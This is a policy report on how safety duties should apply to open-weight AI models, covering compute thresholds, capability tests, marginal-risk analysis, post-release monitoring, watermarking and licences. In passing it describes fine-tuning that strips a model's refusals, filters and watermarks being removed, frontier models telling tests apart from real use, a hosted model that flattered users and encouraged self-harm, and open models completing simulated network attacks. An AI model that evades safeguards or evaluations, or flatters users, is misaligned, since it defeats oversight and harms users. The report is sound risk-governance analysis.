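# Mandatory versus voluntary safety obligations for open-weight AI models

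## What is an open-weight model, and what makes a safety duty binding or voluntary?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download, run and alter. Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Meta's Llama are well-known examples. Anthropic's Claude is not open-weight, because people can use it only through servers that Anthropic or its partners control. Governments have begun to impose safety duties on AI developers but have not agreed on how those duties should apply to developers of open-weight models. Legal duties are harder to justify for models that pose little risk, because they would prevent little harm and burden many small developers.

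### What a downloader gets

A language model works by converting text into numbers, multiplying and adding those numbers through many layers, and scoring each word or word fragment that might come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and they start out random. During training, the developer has the model predict the next word across a vast body of text and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The trained weights contain what the model has learned, so a copy of them, with a modest amount of code to run them, is a working copy of the model.

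In October 2026, the French company Mistral published the roughly one trillion weights of its Large 4 model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). At two bytes per weight, a common format, they take up about two terabytes.

Whoever has the file can run the model on their own hardware, without an account and without the developer knowing. A hospital can use the model on patient records that it would never send to an outside company. Downloaders can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data, and this costs very little compared with the original training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, lists minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking as typical uses of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning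 can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

Downloaders can then publish their changed versions of the model, which are called derivative models. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen alone in its summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, with about 180 to 210 more appearing each day. Some derivatives are in practice new models, while others are the same model compressed to fit on a smaller machine.

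Most open models are very different from Mistral's. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, reported from the same Hugging Face study that models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads among models of known size, while those above 100 billion account for 1%. Of the nearly three million public model repositories on Hugging Face, 85.6% have been downloaded fewer than 200 times. Download counts are a rough guide, since one company's automated system can fetch the same file thousands of times, and a small model is not automatically safe. Still, if lawmakers wrote a rule for "open models" with a trillion-parameter system in mind, most of the models it covered would be rarely downloaded ones.

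With a hosted model, the user sends a request to the developer's server and gets back an answer, while the weights stay on the server. The developer can therefore log, filter and rate-limit requests, and cut off a customer. When the developer fixes a flaw, every user gets the fix at once.

*Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes between a model's availability, meaning whether people can get the file, and its accessibility, meaning whether they can use it. Using a model with two terabytes of weights takes a cluster of specialised chips. Cloud companies rent out suitable hardware, so the barrier is largely money and skill. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude that the danger of malicious fine-tuning of the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. The framework was developed jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation,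 and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models.

### Degrees of openness, and the quarrel over "open source"

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out a scale that many later writers use. It runs from models that nobody outside the company can access to models released with everything used to make them. Hosted access is towards the closed end. Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model as well as query it, but both happen on machines the host controls. The next step is a gated download, where the developer sends the model file only to applicants it has approved. With open weights, anyone can download the file, but usually not the training data or code. A fully open release includes those too.

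Solaiman called gating unreliable for downloadable models because an approved user can pass the file on, though she thought it still posed some obstacle. Developers have also tried to control timing through staged release, giving access to vetted testers first, then through a hosted service, and publishing the weights last or not at all. OpenAI did something similar with its GPT-2 model in 2019, publishing four sizes of increasing power over nine months. In 2022, Stability AI opened a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion first, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

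People often call any downloadable model "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objects to this usage. Its definition for AI requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Few prominent developers release all of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the required information about data. Some models are fully open, such as the OLMo series from the research institute Ai2.

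Other critics consider the definition too loose. Programmers used to open-source software tend to assume that the training data is the "source" and that a developer should have to publish all of it. The Open Source Initiative asks only for a description of the data when the developer cannot lawfully or practically share it. All Things Open, a site for open-source developers, defended this approach, arguing that data shapes a model through patterns, whereas source code consists of explicit instructions.

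Licences complicate the label further. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), who helped build OLMo, sorts them into permissive licences, which DeepSeek and Qwen use, and custom ones that add conditions. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, for example, requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million. Other licences forbid certain uses, such as weapons work. Such a ban fails the Open Source Initiative's test, which requires permission for any purpose, so a developer that tries to restrict misuse through its licence can lose the name "open source". This matters wherever a law exempts open-source models.

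*Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma) proposes replacing the single scale with separate ratings for data, weights, code and documentation. This makes sense for transparency, since outsiders learn something different from each component. For misuse, the weights matter most because, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues, they are what a person needs to repurpose a model, whatever the licence permits and whatever else the developer has withheld.

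### Publication cannot be undone

A developer cannot take back weights that it has published. Hugging Face and similar sites can delete a file, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but copies survive on other sites and on private disks. Tse and colleagues point out that a company can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. A regulator that finds a hosted model dangerous can order the developer to switch it off. It cannot do the same for an open-weight model, so legal requirements mostly have to be met before release.

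The developer also loses control of how people use the model. It cannot see who is running the model or for what purpose. Anyone who downloads the model can train away its refusals or leave out the filtering software that came with it. Users may also weaken its safeguards without meaning to, because fine-tuning on ordinary data can erode them. If the developer publishes a corrected version, nobody has to install it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that open-weight models spread across borders, which limits what any one country's law can achieve. A law can bind a developer within its jurisdiction but has little effect on copies abroad.

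None of this is a harm in itself, and the hospital with its patient records wants a model that no outside company can watch or withdraw. How much irreversibility matters depends on what the model can do. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, accordingly warns that open release creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse "for models with dangerous capabilities". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. Tse and colleagues omit the condition about capability and cite that sentence as if it covered open weights in general. This overstates the report's claim in a way that favors their framework, whose co-author publishes some of the most capable open models.

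Even a weak model that is judged low-risk at release may pose more risk later. Better fine-tuning methods or new tools may make the same weights more capable, and by then the developer cannot undo the release.

### From a company's own policy to a licence

The obligations that a developer might face differ a good deal in force. The table runs roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Obligation | What holds the developer to it | Example |
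| --- | --- | --- |
| Company policy | Only itself: it writes the rules and can rewrite them | Meta's 2025 framework for deciding which models are too dangerous to release |
| Public pledge | Its reputation | The Frontier AI Safety Commitments that sixteen companies made around the Seoul summit in 2024 |
| Voluntary code | Nothing, unless a customer or insurer insists | The AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency |
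| Voluntary code recognised in law | The law behind the code, which the developer may satisfy in another way | The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
| Mandatory disclosure | A regulator can penalise silence | The EU AI Act's demand for a public summary of training data |
| Mandatory testing | A regulator can penalise a failure to test | The EU AI Act's demand for adversarial testing of models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones |
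| Release approval | Release is unlawful until an authority agrees | The licence that a new medicine needs before sale |
| Liability | A court can order it to compensate the people harmed | The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software marketed after 9 December 2026 |

Voluntary safety duties are weak mainly because each developer decides for itself which ones to adopt. Özcan and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. In February 2026, IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* reported that legal requirements were starting to take shape in a small number of regulatory regimes.

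The ordering is loose in places. A public pledge can gain some legal force, since consumer-protection law in many countries forbids companies to deceive their customers, and breaking a safety promise might count as deception. Liability is harder to place. It requires no particular step in advance, and someone harmed by a derivative model may struggle to show whether the original developer or the person who altered it was at fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats that question as unsettled. Yet the prospect of heavy damages could well change a developer's behaviour more than a modest fine for a missing document.

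### Two questions inside "mandatory or voluntary"

The phrase "mandatory or voluntary" conflates whether a duty is binding with whether the law prescribes how to meet it. This can cause confusion about the EU's Code of Practice, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls non-binding a few lines before giving a date for its full enforcement. Both descriptions make sense because developers must meet the duties in the AI Act, which a regulator can enforce, but may choose whether to do so by following the Code or in another way.

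Whether a safety obligation is legally binding is separate from how specific it is. NIST's framework describes detailed practices but doesn't require developers to use them. Liability law is binding but prescribes almost nothing, so developers have to work out what care it requires. A statute that prohibited releasing a model without a specific test would be both binding and specific, while a pledge to "develop AI responsibly" is neither.

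For open-weight developers, how a law requires them to meet a safety duty can matter as much as the duty itself. Tse and colleagues found that many protocols in an existing risk framework assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. Nobody can do these things with published weights, so a developer could not comply with a law that prescribed them, even if its model were harmless. The same developer might easily satisfy a law that required it to keep risk low but let it choose the method. An open-source advocate can therefore consistently accept a binding duty and oppose a prescribed method, and a regulator can want a firm duty without wanting to specify the test for meeting it.

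It also matters who owes the duty and to whom. A regulator might need to know that the model exists and what its developer tested. Companies that build on the model inherit its flaws and need to know about them. People whom the model injures want compensation, possibly from someone who only fine-tuned it. The developer may be Alibaba, or a student who uploaded one of those 151,448 derivatives. What should the maker of a low-risk open model owe, and to whom?

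## How is a low-risk model told apart from a dangerous one?

Lawmakers need a way to identify low-risk models before they can lighten the duties on them. Nobody can tell how dangerous a model is by inspecting its weights, so people use indirect measures. Lawmakers have mostly used the amount of computation that went into training, sometimes alongside the developer's size. Evaluators measure what the model can do and how far it trails the best models. Many researchers who study openness prefer to assess marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the harm people can already do. These tests often give different results for the same model.

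### Training compute and developer size

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer spends on training a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or word fragment. For each token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, then about four more operations to work out how to adjust that parameter. "Active" parameters are the ones used for a given token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small share of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion of them per token.

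For a model with 70 billion parameters, all active, and 15 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B also uses all its parameters on every token. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on nearly as many tokens, 15.5 trillion, but the model has far fewer active parameters, so its total is only 3.0 × 10^24, about a thirteenth of Llama's.

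*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) gives two thresholds that governments have used to identify the most advanced models, 10^25 operations in the EU AI Act and 10^26 in the US executive order of October 2023. President Trump has since revoked the order, but California later adopted the same threshold. Of the three models above, only Llama exceeds the lower threshold, and none reaches the higher one.

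DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro, a 2026 model, came very close to the lower threshold of 10^25 operations. DeepSeek lists 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion training tokens, which works out to 9.4 × 10^24 operations or slightly more. About two trillion more tokens would have brought it to the threshold. If all 1.6 trillion of its parameters had been active for every token, the total would have been about 3.1 × 10^26, above both thresholds.

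Falling below a line does not make a model weak. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability index and also estimates training compute:

| Model | Released | Training compute | EU line (10^25) | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (closed) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Above | 126 |
| Kimi K2 (open) | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Below | 141 |
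| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | Above | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Below | 148 |

Developers keep finding better data, designs and training methods, so a fixed amount of compute yields a more capable model each year. Kimi K2 beats the original GPT-4 by a wide margin with a seventh of the compute. The difference between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 is within the margin of error, though Moonshot probably used less than a tenth of the compute. The rule of thumb also covers only the main training run, so it leaves out the work DeepSeek did afterward to train several specialist versions of V4 and merge their skills into one model.

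A developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts, and a regulator can check it without agreeing on a test of danger. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to examine first, but low compute is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

Developer size is an even rougher guide. Some US laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers above a revenue level, which spares small firms costs they could not bear. But revenue measures what a company can afford, and a developer with little revenue can still release a dangerous model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training Meta's Llama 2 series cost about $6 million, based on chip rental prices at the time. Someone who strips the safeguards from another developer's model and republishes it may have no revenue.

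### Measured capability

Testing a model directly avoids some of this guesswork. Many large developers have published safety policies under which they add safeguards or hold a model back if its measured ability in a field such as cyberattack or biological weapons passes a set threshold (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Anthropic, for example, kept its Mythos model from the general public in spring 2026 because of the model's hacking ability.

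Capability tests can flag a model that falls below a compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took about 4.9 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly half the EU's threshold. Yet according to Zhang, OpenAI found before the model's release in August 2025 that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the closed o3 model on a test of hands-on biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models on that test, some of them open, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

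Exempting low-risk models requires evidence that they are safe, but capability tests are better at finding danger. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who made this point to Canada's House of Commons in February 2026. That month, Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Tse and colleagues add, in the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI, that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a good test result may not hold in real use.

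This matters most for models close to a threshold. If a small model fails beginner-level tasks even after skilled testers have fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible, that is fairly good evidence that it is low-risk. Most of the rarely downloaded models on Hugging Face would probably fail too, though almost nobody has tested them.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Another approach compares an open model with the best closed ones. If a closed model with the same abilities has been in public use for a year without disaster, the open model may seem less alarming. Several groups have measured how far open models lag behind closed ones, and most express the lag in months.

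*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British institute AISI in July 2026, gives the most detailed estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. AISI gave each model 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. The easiest were puzzles for technically minded beginners, while eight normally take more than ten years' experience. AISI then matched each open model to closed models with similar success rates and compared release dates. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier, even though it falls just short of the EU's compute threshold.

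AISI also ran the models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI combined the results of both kinds of test and estimated that leading open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

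AISI thought its setup slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. But the simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't guarantee success against a well-protected company. AISI gave less weight to the range results, which come from only a few simulated networks.

Other estimates of the lag are similar. Epoch AI measured general capability from January to May 2026 and found that the best open model trailed the leading model by an average of four months. For each day, it identified the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. When the open model's score had to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch AI also warned that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and that closed developers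 keep some of their best models unreleased, so the true gap may be larger. On hacking alone, Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

A model can be only a few months behind the strongest models and still be much less capable. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, although AISI put it only a few months behind. Both were right, because in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. AISI cautioned in July that its estimate of the lag did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

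Moonshot launched its latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. By December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) had reported that it did about as well as Anthropic's June 2026 model on three new ranges with stronger defences. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held while the hacking ability of openly available models had risen.

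If open-weight models trail the frontier by six months, defenders have six months to prepare before a frontier ability becomes available without safeguards. That ability may still be dangerous when it arrives, so the lag alone can't show that a model is low-risk. An open model that stayed exactly six months behind would keep getting more capable, and a rule that treated "six months behind" as low-risk would exempt stronger models every year.

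### Marginal risk

The marginal-risk test starts from a reasonable complaint. Early warnings about open models often showed that a model could help with something harmful, without asking whether people could already do it with a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for a proper assessment, adapted from the way computer-security experts analyse threats:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
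2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk that remains.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven studies of different harms, from phishing and disinformation to biological weapons, and found six of the seven incomplete. They stressed that this did not make the studies wrong, but meant that the studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the danger. In biology, for instance, an open model could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but such information was also available on the internet.

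Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases. In the first, people use AI to find flaws in software automatically. They concluded that the marginal risk was low because attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same tools to find and fix the flaws first, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models.

The second case was fake sexual images of real people. People had long been able to make these with Photoshop, but open image models could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and then anyone could produce the pictures without skill. The models ran on a phone or laptop, their safeguards were easy to remove, and people had already been harmed. The marginal risk was considerable and the defences were weak. Such models fall far below either compute threshold, so a regulator who looked only at compute would class them as harmless.

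The conclusion about intimate images has held up better than the one about software flaws. The 2024 paper assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that growing capability would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI favours attackers, at least in the short term. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that an open-weight model completed all of the cyber range "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. A one-in-ten success rate is not very reassuring when attempts are cheap. AISI estimated that a full run on the range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, against about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models.

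None of this proves that criminals have done more damage with open models than they would have without them. But it does mean that the 2024 finding of low marginal risk can't be assumed to apply to the models of late 2026. The assumption about defenders now depends largely on how far open models lag behind closed ones, and on developers of closed models giving defenders early access during that lag.

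The evidence on biological risk has changed too. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave would-be attackers no significant advantage over the internet in finding information. But the models OpenAI tested in 2025 did well on practical troubleshooting, which is harder to look up. According to Zhang, OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities, even though other open models did about as well on the troubleshooting test.

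A marginal-risk assessment also depends heavily on what the assessor compares the model with. Kimi K3, for example, reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average. That was a moderate advance over GLM-5.2, the best open model until then, which reached step 11, and a very large advance over a world without open models. But Kimi K3 seemed to add nothing compared with the leading closed models, which reached step 28.5 on average.

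That last comparison is misleading because UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the closed models' safeguards for the test, while the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A fair comparison would need to estimate how often the closed models' safeguards fail against a determined attacker, and Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed release is safe. But Zhang notes that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. A developer allowed to choose its own baseline can make almost any model look low-risk.

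### A framework that combines the tests

Tse and colleagues tried in November 2026 to combine several of these tests into one judgement. They ask developers to weigh four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where and under what oversight people will run the model.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, from a careless user to a well-funded attacker.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model makes possible once its safeguards are gone.
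- **Societal resilience:** how well society can resist the harm and recover from it.

The first three dimensions together determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of that risk society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can absorb. There is no formula and no separate pass mark for each dimension, so two honest assessors could reach different answers.

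An open model counts as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Suppose a company's hosted model can explain how to attack a certain kind of network. Refusals, monitoring and account bans will stop some of the people who try to use that ability, so the company may reasonably accept the risk. If the company publishes the weights, those barriers largely disappear. The model also becomes available to everyone at once, including a skilled team that can remove its refusals and republish it for people who could never have removed them themselves. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it.

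Tse and colleagues do not specify whether the threshold for open models should be slightly or drastically lower. They acknowledge that customers can sometimes remove a hosted model's safeguards through its fine-tuning service, which narrows the difference between hosted and open models. They also think that open models help defenders, and that safety work by the community could allow the threshold to rise over time, but they do not quantify any of these effects.

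Under their societal resilience test, the same model may be acceptable in a society with strong cyber defences and unacceptable in one without them, but published weights are available in both. A developer in a well-defended country could therefore use the test to justify a release whose harms occur elsewhere.

After weighing the dimensions, the developer places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
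| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publishes the weights, with documentation, basic safety practices and a way to collect reports of problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures | Releases in stages, limits access to approved users, or offers a hosted version while it decides about the weights |
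| Red | The model crosses a "red line", an outcome that the framework treats as unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release |

The green zone is a useful definition of a low-risk open model because it covers modified versions others might make as well as the version the developer uploads. Open release causes the most trouble in the yellow zone, because the developer can no longer manage a moderate risk by screening customers and filtering requests. Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 is a possible example of a yellow-zone model. Citing dual-use risks, the company gave the model to vetted security partners first, then opened wider hosted access, and published the weights last.

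Separately from the zones, Tse and colleagues base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models that exceed them should get the most intensive evaluation, outside audits and continued monitoring. Models that equal them should go through standardised tests. Models well below the frontier need only simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry and the open-source community.

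This lighter tier is the part most relevant to low-risk models, and it is sensible for the great majority of them. But the passage doesn't define "well below" the frontier, and it shares the weakness of measuring by distance. A model can be well below today's frontier and still be more capable than any model was a few years ago. In the capability table above, Kimi K2 scores 15 points higher than the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which was then the frontier. The zones partly correct for this because they depend on the harm a model could do, not on its rank. If a model's zone and its distance from the frontier conflict, a regulator would do better to follow the zone.

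### When small increments add up

Tse and colleagues take a more basic objection to the marginal-risk test from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Each release might add only a little risk compared with the model before it, and so pass the test, but the total added over many releases could become large.

Epoch AI's index of general ability shows how small increases can add up to a large one. Five models released between May 2025 and April 2026 scored progressively higher: an updated DeepSeek-R1 (142.2), a large Qwen3 model (145.8), DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5), Kimi K2.5 (148.2) and Kimi K2.6 (151.6). Each scored less than four points above the one before, and the uncertainty around each score spans about nine points or more, so an assessor who compared each model only with the previous one could have called every change negligible. The total increase over the eleven months was 9.4 points,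 more than the 8.2 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index doesn't measure danger, but an assessor who tracked hacking skill in this way could make the same mistake.

Defenders of the marginal test can reasonably reply that once the weights of one model are public, withholding a slightly better one removes none of the existing risk and loses all the benefits of the new release. Risk also doesn't simply accumulate, because defences improve too. If companies repair their software faster than open models improve at attacking it, many small advances in capability might add up to no increase in harm. Steps three and five of the method by Kapoor and colleagues are meant to account for these defences.

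The reply works as long as defences keep up and no increment crosses an important boundary. Completing an entire attack without human help may be such a boundary, since it enables attacks by people who could not have performed the individual steps. GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11, and about a month later Moonshot released a model that could sometimes finish. Kapoor and colleagues said that their method was not a complete guide to release decisions. It provides no way to weigh benefits against risks, and it does not cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

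Given this objection, one comparison is not enough. A developer can judge whether withholding a model would do any good by asking what it adds to those already available. To find out whether the overall danger is growing, someone also has to compare new models with a fixed reference point, such as the open models of two years earlier, or with an absolute limit on capability. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends have shifted the threshold. A single developer has little reason to do this well, because its competitors' releases make up most of the trend and it gains nothing by being the first to stop. A public body such as AISI is better placed to track the trend.

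For most open models, however, the objection is weak. A model that is no better than existing open ones at anything dangerous, and no cheaper or easier to misuse, adds almost nothing to the total risk, and even a thousand such releases add very little. The comparison has to cover the harms that particular model could cause, because an image generator may be useless for hacking but still make it much easier to produce fake sexual pictures of a classmate.

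## Can a developer monitor or restrict a model after publishing its weights?

Many of the duties in AI safety rules begin only after release. A developer may have to identify its users, log what they do, suspend those who abuse the model, filter its output, label that output as AI-generated, report serious incidents, correct faults and, in the worst case, withdraw the model. A developer can do all of this for a model it hosts, but once it publishes the weights, it can do some of these things only in part and others not at all.

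Suppose a bank sends a developer fifty messages that criminals wrote to the bank's customers while posing as its staff. The bank has reason to think the criminals used the developer's model to write them. The developer's options depend on whether the criminals use the model through the developer's servers or run a downloaded copy on their own machine.

### Finding and stopping the criminals

With a hosted model, the criminals need an account. The developer may have taken a payment card or checked identity documents, a banking practice known as "know your customer". If it keeps logs, it can search them for the fifty messages, find the accounts that produced them and see what else those accounts were used to request. Then it can close the accounts, block others used in the same way and give the records to the police. Criminals can come back under false names, but this takes time and leaves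 evidence.

If the criminals downloaded the weights, the developer has no account to suspend and no record of the messages. It also can't confirm that the bank identified the right model, since many other models could have written the same fifty messages. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) describes the same difficulty with cyberattacks, which investigators struggle to trace to a particular open model because the attacker's use of it isn't recorded.

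A download ends a host's powers over a model "with respect to that copy", according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Many developers of open models also sell hosted access to them, and they keep full control over those customers' access. Criminals might also rent an open model from a cloud company, which could keep logs and close their account. The developer cannot monitor or restrict a copy on a private machine.

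### Filtering and marking the output

A filter is a separate program that checks a user's request, the model's answer or both. After the bank's letter, a host could add a filter for messages that impersonate bank staff and run every customer's requests through it from then on. Developers of open models can publish filters too, as Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have done (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). But the criminals can run the model without the filter, just as they can remove the model's trained refusals.

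Tse and colleagues still see some value in published filters, which help prevent accidental misuse, deter unskilled abusers and give companies that build on the model a starting point for their own safeguards. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot, for example, has good reason to leave the filter on.

Marking a model's output has a similar weakness. A host can attach signed metadata to an image or put a watermark in the output itself. In text, the software that chooses each word usually adds the watermark by favouring some words over others, in a pattern that readers don't notice but a detector can find in a long enough passage. Someone who downloads the weights can run them with ordinary software that adds no pattern. Researchers have tried to train the pattern into the weights instead, but Casper and colleagues cite evaluations in which common modifications to open models made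 such marks undetectable.

Marking is nevertheless a legal duty in the EU, and California has also passed a marking law. Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their output since 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had until 2 December. A voluntary code of practice published in June explains how to comply, and the European Commission has confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the code usually calls for two layers of marking, but only one for plain text, and it makes internal logging optional. Text under 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) needs no watermark. Many scam messages are shorter than that, so even a host that followed the code might not have marked the fifty messages.

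The Article 50 duty to mark outputs falls on systems such as chatbots, not on the models inside them. The law firm William Fry advises that systems released under open-source licences remain fully subject to Article 50, while the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that general-purpose models are outside its scope. A developer that only publishes the weights of such a model therefore has no duty to mark, although the Commission's guidelines encourage it to. According to JD Supra's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released*, the first draft of the code of practice suggested that open-weight models should have marking trained into their weights. Freshfields reports that the final version softened the requirements for models.

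De Gregorio argued that whoever runs an application should have to mark its output, since they control the software that produces it. This is sensible for honest businesses, but it does nothing about criminals, who do not intend to mark their messages.

### Reporting, correcting and withdrawing

A developer can report an incident it knows about even if it has no control over the model. A host could tell a regulator how many accounts took part in the fraud, what they asked for and when the fraud stopped. The developer of an open model could pass on the bank's letter, the fifty messages and its own view of whether the model could have written them. Its report would be less detailed but still informative. The developer can also improve its chances of hearing about incidents by giving outsiders an address to write to.

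A duty to look for incidents is much harder to meet. According to Tse and colleagues, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice expects developers of the most capable open models to track serious incidents as well as report them. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code's drafters recognised how difficult it is to monitor misuse after release. For open-weight models, the drafters placed more emphasis on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model.

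An open model is much harder to correct than a hosted one, as two OpenAI releases show. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI switched back to an earlier version. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not have reversed this release if evaluators had found the same fault.

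A developer can publish a corrected version of a model, but the effect depends on who has the faulty one, so corrections work much better against accidents than against misuse. If a model gives wrong drug doses, the hospitals that use it want the correction and will probably install it once they hear of it. Some may repair their own copies, which a hosted model's customers cannot do. Criminals using a model that helps with fraud will keep the version they have.

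A host's bluntest response is to switch off its model, which cuts off honest customers along with the criminals. With an open model, the criminals' private copy would keep working even if every website deleted the file. Tse and colleagues conclude that if an open model proves unacceptably dangerous after release, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem. Here, that mostly means the bank and its customers, who can learn to recognise the messages.

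### Forbidding misuse in the licence

A developer can use a licence to forbid uses of a model that it cannot prevent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted 162 types of licence on Hugging Face, some of which ban particular uses. The paper gives the example of Google's terms for its Gemma models, which listed forbidden uses and required anyone who passed on the model, or a derivative, to include a copy of the terms. A licence won't deter criminals who already risk prison for fraud. The restrictions are aimed at businesses and other developers who mean to obey the law, and they can only work if those users see the terms.

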